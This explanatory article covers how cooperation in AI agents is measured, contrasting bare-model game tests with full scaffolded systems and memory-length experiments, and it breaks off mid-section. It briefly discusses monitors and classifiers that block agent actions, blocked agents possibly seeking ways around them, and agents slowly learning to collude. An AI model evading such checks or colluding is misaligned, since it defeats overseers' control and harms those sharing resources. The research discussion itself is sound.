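# Measuring Cooperation in AI Agents: The Bare Model or the Full Scaffolded System

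## What a cooperation test of AI agents measures

Cooperation tests of AI agents put language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in situations where the parties' interests partly conflict, and measure how often the models choose what serves the group. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, sending messages, spending money or making moves in a game. Companies now leave such agents running for hours, sometimes many at once, and whether the agents will cooperate has become a question for AI safety. The tests range from single-move games to simulated societies that run for days. In the longer runs, the software around the model handles much of the memory and error correction, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting score describes the model at all.

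### The dilemma and the rate

Most of these tests build on social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. A common version pays these points, player A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
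|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A scores higher by defecting whatever B does (game theorists call such an action dominant), and the same is true for B. So two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

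The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which agents choose the action that serves the group. Two agents that play ten rounds make twenty decisions, and if thirteen of those are cooperative, the rate is 65%. The rate doesn't show who cooperated or when. A rate of 50% over the same ten rounds could mean that one agent always cooperated and the other always defected, so they finished with 0 and 50 points. It could also mean that both cooperated in five rounds and both defected in the other five, so they finished with 20 points each. Some researchers report payoffs for this reason, but a payoff score is easy to misread as a cooperation rate.

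### A test close to the bare model

A bare model is a language model that receives only the rules of the situation and whatever record the experimenter supplies. It has no tools, lasting memory, reminders or monitors. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six nearly bare models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts as two because it was tested both with and without reasoning switched on.

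The models played four games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with lower stakes than the one in the table above. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the Public Goods Game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each unit contributed. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers name prices between 2 and 5, and the one with the lower price gets a bonus taken from the other. Step-by-step undercutting leads both down to 2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

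With nothing added to these one-shot games, the recent models almost always defected, most often 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, and even it kept its money about 80% of the time in the Public Goods Game. Defecting maximizes a player's expected points in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates with probability *p*, against one who cooperates with probability *q*, can expect 1 + 2*q* − *p* points. The player can't change *q*, so the best *p* is zero. One of the Gemini transcripts contains exactly this derivation.

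Tewolde and colleagues then added rules to the games under which even a selfish player can do better by cooperating. They call these rules cooperation mechanisms. The scores below are average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | One move, no history | 0.07 |
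| Repetition | The same players meet again, and see the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see a partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.23 |
| Mediation | Players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players may sign an agreement on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 |

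These figures are payoffs, not cooperation rates. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, which is too high for a rate, since rates cannot exceed 1, but possible for a payoff, because one player can gain points at another's expense.

Repetition shows how a mechanism can sustain cooperation. The models were told that another round would follow with 80% probability, which means four further rounds on average. If both players cooperate until somebody defects, and defect forever after that, the first to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, about 4 in all, and so ends up worse off. Tewolde and colleagues proved more generally that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. The large gaps between these mechanisms in the table are therefore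 evidence about how the models handled each set of rules.

The mechanisms change the game, but the player is still a model that reads one prompt and returns one answer. Even when the game is repeated, the experimenter pastes the history into the prompt as text. Tewolde and colleagues leave scaffolded agents to future research.

### One decision inside a full agent system

A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and workflow. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) uses "scaffolding" for what assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. But because scaffolds keep reassembling the prompt during a run, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses a single term for the whole layer. The full agent system is the model together with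 its scaffold and whatever oversight it runs under. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, developers who evaluate "an agent" are evaluating the harness and model together.

Bui describes an open-source coding agent, OpenDev, in enough detail to trace how it makes a single decision. OpenDev was not built to play games, but suppose a system like it has reached the fortieth round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can also exchange messages.

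First, the scaffold has to give the model a record of what has happened so far, because the model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, resends the conversation with every request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The input grows at each step, but a model's context window limits how much text one call can hold, including the output. Before the text reaches that limit, the scaffold compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. OpenDev starts replacing old tool results with brief references when the window is 80% full, and has a model summarize the conversation at 99%. When OpenDev prompts a model to think before acting, it supplies a summary of at most 500 characters and the latest six exchanges word for word.

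What those 500 characters include could greatly affect how much an agent cooperates. If the summary keeps a partner's defection in round 12 but drops the apology that followed, the agent has a stronger reason to retaliate than the full record would give it. Bui found that early versions that relied on summaries alone lost file paths and variable names, and the agent then referred to files that did not exist. There is no obvious reason why summaries would preserve promises any better. Scaffolds also differ widely in how they manage context. Among the coding agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares, some do not manage it at all, while one lets the model start the compaction. The same model could therefore reach round 40 with quite different records of the earlier rounds, depending on its scaffold.

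The scaffold may also fetch notes from outside the current conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude save files and read them when needed in later sessions, and OpenDev selects entries from a "playbook" of lessons it drew from earlier work. A stored lesson that a certain partner is unreliable would lower the cooperation rate from the first round on, regardless of what the partner does in this game.

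OpenDev also reminds the model of its instructions during a task, because agents can stop following an instruction that is still in their input. In Bui's example, an agent told to run tests after every edit does so at first but stops after some twenty tool calls. Bui saw this consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. OpenDev checks for eight warning signs, such as a claim to have finished with tasks still open, and inserts a short message just before the next call to the model. It presents the message as coming from the user because, in early trials, the models complied noticeably more often with that than with a system-level instruction. In a social dilemma, the content of the reminder would matter a great deal. An operator might have written "Maximize your own points" or "stay within the shared limit" at the start, and repeating one or the other would push the cooperation rate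 in opposite directions.

Now the model proposes an action, in OpenDev usually as a tool call. This is the only point in the sequence that resembles a move in CoopEval, and even here the scaffold can interfere. If the same call with the same arguments turns up three times among the last twenty, OpenDev skips it and inserts a warning to try a different approach. That is sensible protection against an agent stuck on a missing file. But an experimenter who had agents submit their moves through a tool, and forgot to include the round number, would find steady cooperators interrupted at their third cooperative move and urged to do something else. (Steady defectors too.)

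Last, a permission check or a monitor allows or blocks the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action its coding agent proposes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the model usually tries another approach or asks the user. In Anthropic's own experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. But such a classifier checks for damage, so it would probably allow an agent to take more than its share of a common budget.

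When a monitor does catch selfish moves, a test can report two different cooperation rates. Suppose a model proposes 60 cooperative and 40 selfish actions, the monitor blocks 30 of the selfish ones, and the model then chooses a cooperative alternative each time. The cooperation rate is 60% if we count the model's first proposals and 90% if we count what the system did. Both rates are correct, but reporting only one means choosing whether to measure the model or the whole system.

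### Why long runs need stabilizers

Several parts in this sequence are stabilizers, which developers add to a scaffold to keep a long-running agent coherent. Examples include a memory summary, a repeated reminder and a reset. A model that remembers nothing between calls and can read only a limited amount of text at once could not complete a run of several days without some way to carry state forward, so removing every stabilizer would often leave no run to measure.

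The other reason for them is drift, a gradual, uninstructed change in an agent's behavior over a long run. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as progressive degradation, and distinguishes departure from the original intent, breakdown of consensus among agents, and the appearance of unintended strategies. The wider definition is more useful for studying cooperation, because a group of agents could slowly become more generous to one another, or slowly learn to collude, without getting worse at anything.

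Developers design stabilizers around the weaknesses of particular models, so a stabilizer can stop being useful when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish its work as it neared the end of its context window, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's engineers added resets, in which a fresh context takes over with only a handoff note from the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and the resets only added overhead. Two models in an identical scaffold may therefore be getting very different amounts of help from it, and a reset that no longer helps still erases everything about the other players that the handoff note omits.

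### How bare is a bare model?

Even the plainest test gives models more than the rules of the game. The prompts that Tewolde and colleagues used tell each model that its objective is to maximize its total points. They reasonably defend this as the usual assumption of game theory, without which the games would not be dilemmas. But the near-total defection they found therefore shows how models behave when told to maximize their own points, not how the same models would behave with no stated goal.

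The prompts also call the actions A0 and A1 and leave out the names of the games, to keep models from reciting a familiar strategy. This worked only partly, since the Gemini transcript with the derivation also identifies the game as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma. Some prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning and others forbid any explanation. The models output a probability for each action, and the experimenters' software draws the move from those probabilities. That format may account for some of GPT-4o's apparent cooperativeness. In some cases its output identified one action as dominant but still split the probability between actions, in order to "stay unpredictable". The experimenters also choose how many past rounds to show. Under reputation, showing fewer rounds was associated with more cooperative outcomes, while under repetition the number made little difference.

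A model's behavior in a test depends on its post-training as well as its prompt. In post-training, developers teach a model that can already continue text to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems. Tewolde and colleagues found that models defected even with reasoning switched off, and they speculate that this is because developers now train all modern models on written-out reasoning. If they are right, switching reasoning off does not undo the effects of that training. Calling a model "bare" can therefore only mean that the experimenter has added little to it and has reported what was added.

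Some researchers regard a stabilized agent as an engineered substitute that hides what the model itself would do, so they want tests as close to the bare model as possible. Others answer that the full agent system is the realistic thing to study, because deployed agents run with such supports too, and because behavior arises from a model embedded in a system with memory, planning and tools, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*.

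## The case for testing the model and the case for testing the whole system

Suppose ten agents share a budget for two weeks and choose the action that serves the group in 90% of their decisions. Their scaffold keeps notes on past dealings, repeats the spending rules every morning and blocks any withdrawal above a limit. The 90% figure is useful to a company that plans to run this same system, but less clearly useful to one that wants to put the same language model into a product with different notes, rules and limits.

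### Why the score may belong to the scaffold

The argument for treating the ten agents as stand-ins starts from the fact that stabilizers help choose an agent's actions. One cooperation contest depended entirely on this. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest whose entrants built agents for simulated social situations, among them haggling, collective action by workers and a reality show. They write an agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, as

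π = LLM(*f*(*o*))

where *o* is what the agent observes, *f* is the scaffold that turns the observation into a prompt, and LLM is the language model that answers. Entrants only had to submit *f*. The organizers didn't want teams with larger budgets to win by using a stronger model, which would also have confounded the comparison. So when one entry cooperated better than another, the difference came from the scaffold, or from how well that scaffold suited the model.

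Smith and colleagues mention that an *f* of this kind can add persistent memory, perform numerical computation, impose logical constraints and preprocess complex observations. If a team's scaffold calculated the equal split before every offer and gave it to the model as the price to name, almost any model would haggle fairly.

Engineers face the same problem outside games. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and don't know why. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (Souza and Machado, 2026) warns that people misread results when they evaluate only the whole system, and it proposes linking each observed behavior to the components involved.

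The case for testing the model also relies on the fact that developers use the same weights, the numbers learned in training, in many products. A coding agent and a purchasing agent may have identical weights but entirely different scaffolds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers play alike in competitive settings but differ in cooperative ones. It attributes this to a "strategic personality embedded in each model", which would affect the outcome whenever such models negotiate contracts or buy supplies. If that is right, an uncooperative tendency would be present in every product that uses the weights, and a test in one well-designed scaffold could miss it. But the paper leaves open whether these tendencies carry over to natural-language dealings with real money at stake.

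For these reasons, the 90% score is weak evidence about the model. Its strength depends on how an uncooperative model would have scored in the same scaffold. Suppose a cooperative model would reach 90% in eight runs out of ten, and an uncooperative one in six. A score of 90% then favors the conclusion that the model is cooperative by only 8 to 6. If the scaffold blocked every selfish act, both models would always score 100%, and the score could not be used to tell them apart.

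Better evidence about the model would have to predict its behavior somewhere else. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have tried to measure tendencies in this way. They adapt item response theory, a statistical method for tests that separates the ability of the test taker from the difficulty of the question. More ability is always better, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task, so they give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. A model whose propensity is θ then succeeds with probability

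P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter *a* sets how sharply the probability falls at the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The first curve is close to zero when θ is far below *l*, and the second is close to zero when θ is far above *u*.

In one example, a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. The red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model's answers to many such questions give a rough estimate of its θ.

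Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models toward one end or the other of four such scales, and the propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. This supports the idea that a tendency can be more than an artifact of one test. But the four scales measure preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to make claims about things one doesn't know, not cooperation. The method also doesn't require a bare model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which adds further traits, describes using system prompts to shift the subject, which can be "an LLM or an AI agent", along each scale. System prompts are part of a scaffold, so the method measures a model under certain instructions.

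### Why even a bare test uses a scaffold

One argument for testing the full agent system is that companies deploy full systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks usually test bare models, while real deployments wrap those models in complex scaffolds. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) compares testing a model alone to examining an engine. This comparison supports both kinds of testing. A car's safety also depends on its brakes and steering, which nobody can test on an engine stand. But manufacturers put the same engine into several cars, which is a good reason to test it separately.

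A more basic argument is that repeated cooperation can't be tested on a bare model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a model by itself as stateless, and a repeated game needs state. Even a strategy as simple as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, requires the player to know that move. A model that gets only the rules in round 12 has no move to copy and can't tell which round it is in, so it has to play as if the game had just begun.

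Someone therefore has to supply a history, and with it a scaffold. In Smith and colleagues' notation, leaving out *f* is equivalent to choosing an *f* that discards the entire history. Tewolde and colleagues chose one that pastes in the last three rounds, which provides a perfectly accurate, fixed-length memory that deployed agents rarely have. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states more generally that an agent's decisions depend on its accumulated history, including messages from other agents, changes in the environment and the evolving task.

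A defender of bare tests can accept all this and still argue that some scaffolds add less to the model than others. That seems right, since a plain list of moves contains no advice while a morning reminder does. But scaffolds can't always be ranked this way. A word-for-word copy of the last three rounds leaves out a betrayal from ten rounds ago, which a rough summary might keep, and it isn't clear which of the two adds less.

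Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI take the realist position furthest in *Emergence World* (2026). They ran populations of ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town, and they conclude that the proper unit of safety analysis for long-running autonomous agents is the deployed system, meaning the agent population, its environment and the feedback loops between them. They call safety certification based on models in isolation "at best incomplete" and would rather test models in representative mixtures, configured as people will operate them. They still consider short tests of single agents necessary.

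Akkil and colleagues base their case partly on the finding that agents with the same model behaved differently alongside agents with other models. They also cite published impossibility results, including a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behavior, an adversary can find a prompt of limited length that elicits it. They infer that training and filtering alone can't guarantee safety. The inference is sound, and it supports putting hard limits on what agents can do, which they also recommend. It doesn't favor long simulations over short tests, because agents in a town that runs for 15 days also encounter only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

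Another argument for testing whole systems is that agents that pass a test individually can fail when combined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not "compositional", meaning that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. Something similar can happen to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players will each cooperate in 100% of rounds when tested with a partner who always cooperates. But if they play each other and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Their cooperation rate is then 50% until another mistake or the end of the game.

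*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. This works well for a company that owns all the agents, but it is harder for an agent that trades with strangers' agents, because no one party has them all. Carefully testing one full agent system doesn't solve this, because the proof applies to well-scaffolded agents as much as to bare models.

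The idea that safety is a property of the whole system is older than these experiments. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on large models, which typically covers dangers that don't depend on a specific application.

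Narayanan and Kapoor made a well-known case for looking beyond the model to how its output is used in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They observe that a phishing email is just a regular email, and that the harm is in the linked page or the attachment, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other kinds of failure. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction because some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level.

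The point about missing context also applies to cooperation. An agent that empties a fund may not have been told that anyone else draws on it. In that case it would be wrong to call the model selfish, though the fund's other users would still lose the money.

### Replies on both sides

Those who distrust stabilized agents can reply that memory and reminders alone don't make a test realistic. The agents of Akkil and colleagues each keep a log of events, a diary and a table of relationships with twenty available labels, including rival, best friend and romantic partner. They also receive rules against theft, violence and hoarding through a town constitution, notes in the system prompt and warnings attached to the tools. A customer-service product is unlikely to have this combination. Researchers choose stabilizers partly to keep a run going for two weeks, while a company has to think about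 cost, speed and complaints. Researchers who claim their study is realistic should be able to name an actual deployment with similar supports.

A realist can answer by testing each product in its own scaffold. This is close to what Gringras recommends after finding that the same scaffold could affect models very differently. But it quickly gets expensive, because five models, ten scaffolds and four kinds of partner make 200 combinations, and each needs several runs. The results also go out of date. A cooperation score that depended on the resets built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been much less relevant to Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer needed them. Models go out of date too, but many different scaffolds may run the same model while it is in use.

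The best reason to keep testing models separately is probably that many products can share one model. A scaffold that drops promises from its summaries harms the users of one product, but a model's tendency to break promises could appear in every product built on it at about the same time, including products whose makers never tested for it. A test of the bare model may predict each product's behavior less accurately than a test of that product's whole system would, but it may also be the only test anybody runs before most of those products launch.

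The disagreement about oversight is sharper. In Emergence World, the software checks certain preconditions before it carries out a tool call and blocks the call if one fails, "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts". An operator could stop selfish withdrawals from a shared budget in the same way. This would change the outcome but not the model's tendency, which could still appear wherever the check is missing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly criticize evaluations that confuse a model's propensities with refusal or policy mechanisms.

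People who depend on the budget care about what happened to it, so judging the system by that outcome is fair for anyone who keeps the check in place. Blocking an act can also affect the agent's tendency to attempt it. The weights stay the same, but the refusal usually enters the record that the model reads before its next move. After three refusals, an agent might give up, or it might start looking for a way around them.

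Experimenters can avoid part of this dispute by reporting both how often the model proposed cooperating and how often the system actually cooperated. In Anthropic's terms, the first rate comes from the transcript, the full record of a trial, and the second from the outcome, the final state of the environment. Akkil and colleagues logged every tool call, but their main crime figures count only successful punches, thefts and arson. Those figures therefore depend on both how often agents attempted crimes and how often the town allowed the attempts to succeed.

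### A fragile glass in packing material

Philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary objects. On the simplest account of dispositions, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents a well-known counterexample, a fragile glass in careful packing. It wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break.

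The opposite can also happen. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but suppose someone who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart when they hear it struck. The dish then breaks when struck, so it mimics fragility.

For AI agents, these cases are only an illustration. Philosophers do discuss the dispositions of AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for example, considers the theory that to believe or desire something is to have suitable dispositions, and finds that almost every theory it examines suggests that language agents can have beliefs and desires. But whether a stabilizer resembles packing material is a separate question, and the answer depends on the stabilizer.

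A monitor that blocks selfish acts closely resembles the packing around a glass. The model has already proposed the act, and the monitor stops it from having its usual effect. The evidence for the model's tendency is, if anything, better than the evidence for the glass's fragility, because the transcript records the blocked proposal. The haggling scaffold that tells the model which price to name is more like the styrofoam hater, since it produces fair offers whether or not the model has any tendency toward fairness.

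Reminders don't fit either picture. Packing stays outside the glass, but a reminder enters the model's input and helps produce the choice. Lewis (1997) observes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come and go. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and peace and quiet can soothe a man made irascible by annoyances. A reminder to stay within the shared limit seems closest to the peace and quiet. While the reminder lasts, the agent really is less inclined to overspend, and when it stops, the old inclination may return. Further training is more like annealing, because it changes the weights.

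Memory is the hardest case. A player can't be disposed to return last week's favors without some record of them, so memory seems to be part of that disposition. Removing it doesn't uncover a more genuine tendency. A defender of model tests could still say that the bare model is disposed to return favors *when it sees a record of them*, and that memory only supplies the record.

The philosophers Choi and Gundersen treat the glass in a similar way. They argue that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *in the absence of packing*, but is no longer disposed to break when struck. Once the conditions are written out, both descriptions can be true of one object, and the same goes for agents. A model may be disposed to cooperate when it sees the last three rounds and has no instructions about points, and disposed to defect when a scaffold reminds it every hour to maximize its score. Much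 of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these conditions people assume when they say "this model is cooperative."

Some of the disagreement would remain even then. Lewis held that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions wherever they are. If he is right, identical copies of a model's weights have identical dispositions in every scaffold, and a scaffold can only hide or reveal them. Other philosophers think that some dispositions, such as vulnerability, depend on surroundings. The usual example is a key that can open a certain front door and loses that disposition when the owner changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Akkil and colleagues take a similar view of alignment, describing it as partly a function of the population around an agent.

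The comparison with the glass fails in at least two ways. First, the glass breaks when struck without its packing, but a model does nothing without a prompt, and every prompt sets some condition. Second, the glass's fragility rests on a structure that stays the same from one strike to the next, and models may have no equally stable tendency to cooperate. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested frontier models in a simulated economy where agents did tasks to pay for their own upkeep. The models, they write, "do not appear to have very sticky behavioral dispositions" in this area. Reframing the task or suggesting a different role could change the models' behavior dramatically. Perrault and Wilder expect that later models, with more training for autonomous work, may have steadier preferences.

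Perrault and Wilder explain that even steady cooperation can come from different sources. An agent might help a copy of itself because it values the group, or because the two happen to want the same thing. When their interests diverge, only an agent that values the group should keep helping. The researchers suggest changing one condition at a time, such as whether the other agent will find out about the choice. An agent that helps only when the other will find out is probably helping for its own benefit.

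This matters for stabilizers that keep records of behavior. A scaffold that shows each agent's history to its partners works like the reputation rules in CoopEval, so a selfish model may cooperate under it. The scaffold changes the model's incentives rather than hiding its selfishness, and deleting the records would probably end the cooperation.

### Splitting a score into its parts

To get around the counterexamples, the philosophers Manley and Wasserman consider many situations instead of one. They propose that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. A cooperation rate across many scaffolds would measure a model's disposition to cooperate in a similar way. A known weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which cases count and how much weight each one gets.

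Statisticians have a standard way to describe scores that vary with two things at once. For model *i* in scaffold *j*:

score = overall mean + model effect (*i*) + scaffold effect (*j*) + interaction effect (*i*, *j*) + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average across all scaffolds is above or below the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average across all models. The interaction effect is what remains for a particular pairing after accounting for the mean and both of these effects, so neither the model nor the scaffold alone explains it. Noise is chance variation between runs.

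Take two hypothetical models, and ignore noise for the moment.

| Cooperation rate | Bare | Scaffolded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| **Model B** | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| **Average** | 65% | 75% | 70% |

Both models average 70%, which is also the overall mean, so the model effect is zero for each. The scaffold effect is −5 points for the bare condition and +5 for the scaffolded one. Adding these effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 65% for model A without the scaffold. A actually scores 80%, so the interaction effect is +15 points. It is −15 for A with the scaffold, −15 for B without it and +15 for B with it.

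Testing only the bare models would show A ahead by 30 points, while testing only the scaffolded agents would show B ahead by 30, and both results would be correct. The scaffold raises scores by 10 points on average, but that average describes neither model, because the scaffold lowers A's score by 20 points and raises B's by 40. Measured by squared deviations from the mean, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 90% of the variation among the four scores, the scaffold alone for 10% and the model alone for none.

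The model effect is zero only when the two conditions are weighted equally, so it doesn't show that the models are equally cooperative in practice, let alone alike. If 90% of real use were scaffolded, the weighted averages would be 62% for A and 86% for B. If 90% were bare, they would be 78% and 54%. This is a numerical version of the philosophers' problem about weighting cases. Any "model effect" is an average over a set of scaffolds in some proportion, and anyone reporting one should specify both the scaffolds and the proportions.

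Within a single column of the table, the gap between two models combines their model effects with their interaction effects, and no amount of data from that column will separate them. Tewolde and colleagues filled one column by comparing several models in nearly bare conditions, and Akkil and colleagues filled another by comparing several models in one elaborate scaffold. Akkil and colleagues write that a high crime count under identical rules shows a propensity "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". Strictly, it shows a difference between models in that town. In their limitations section, they are more careful and present the results as illustrations instead of causal claims about the models. The contest that Smith and colleagues ran has the reverse limitation, since it compared many scaffolds without varying the model, so a winning scaffold might do poorly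 with another model.

Gringras decomposed the variation in this way for 60,112 scored answers from six models, with and without three common scaffolds. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not cooperation. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the type of scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds could still have large effects on individual models, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average. On the sycophancy questions, one scaffold did move two models in opposite directions. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval, from 0 to 0.879, is too wide to support a decision about deployment.

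Experimenters have to treat noise more carefully in repeated games than in a set of separate questions. If 100 decisions were independent, a cooperation rate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. But one early defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation, so the 100 decisions in a run may give little more information than a single observation. Experimenters therefore need several runs of each pairing to tell an interaction effect from an unusual run. Akkil and colleagues repeated their runs and saw the same broad pattern each time, but the figures they report come from one representative run per world.

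The equation still leaves out the other players. Smith and colleagues accounted for them by testing every agent in two kinds of scenario. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent form the majority, joined by a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent is in the minority and has to deal with the others' customs. An agent could do well as a visitor by going along with a generous majority, but do badly as a resident, when it and its copies have to resist a few free riders.

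## Experiments that change how much agents remember

Researchers can measure how much a cooperation score depends on the scaffold by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the scaffold at a time. The easiest part to change is history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, because the experimenter only has to include more or fewer rounds in the prompt.

History length may not matter much. Tit for tat needs only the last round to sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player who does well when shown two rounds could play the same way when shown eighty by ignoring the other 78.

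### Nine history lengths

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They ranged in size from Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds in versions of the four CoopEval games. Each copy saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination three times. They prompted the models to reason in writing before each move and to maximize their long-run total payoff, and told them that another round would follow with 99% probability.

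The prompt implied an average of 99 further rounds, compared with four in CoopEval's repeated games, so it gave models even more reason to cooperate.

Even so, longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for a few of the 28.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
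| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100 |

With no history, most models mostly defected, which makes sense for players that can neither reward nor punish. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation a lot. Beyond that, the results varied in ways that neither the model nor the game alone predicts. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma as soon as it could see one round, but its cooperation rate fell sharply in the Trust Game.

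Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations "memory immune" and describe them as cooperating at least 95% of the time at every history length. But in their figures, nine of the ten cooperated far less often with no history, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90% in the Trust Game with ten rounds visible. All ten did stay at 90% or above once the models could see at least two rounds.

The 0.4% cooperation rate for Llama-4-Scout makes its performance look worse than it was. In the Traveler's Dilemma, only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperation. With one round visible, the two copies earned an average of 4 points per round, so they had evidently settled on claiming 4 each. They gave up only a fifth of what they would have earned by both claiming 5.

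Longer histories also made some outcomes less predictable. Llama-4-Scout's three runs of the Public Goods Game gave nearly identical rates with two rounds visible, but with 80 visible the standard deviation between runs was 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that early chance events cause this. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and with 80 rounds visible, both acts stay in the prompt for 80 rounds instead of two.

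### Why longer records lowered cooperation

Another possible explanation is that models handle long prompts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The last column gives the result, next to the rates for genuine records of two and 80 rounds.

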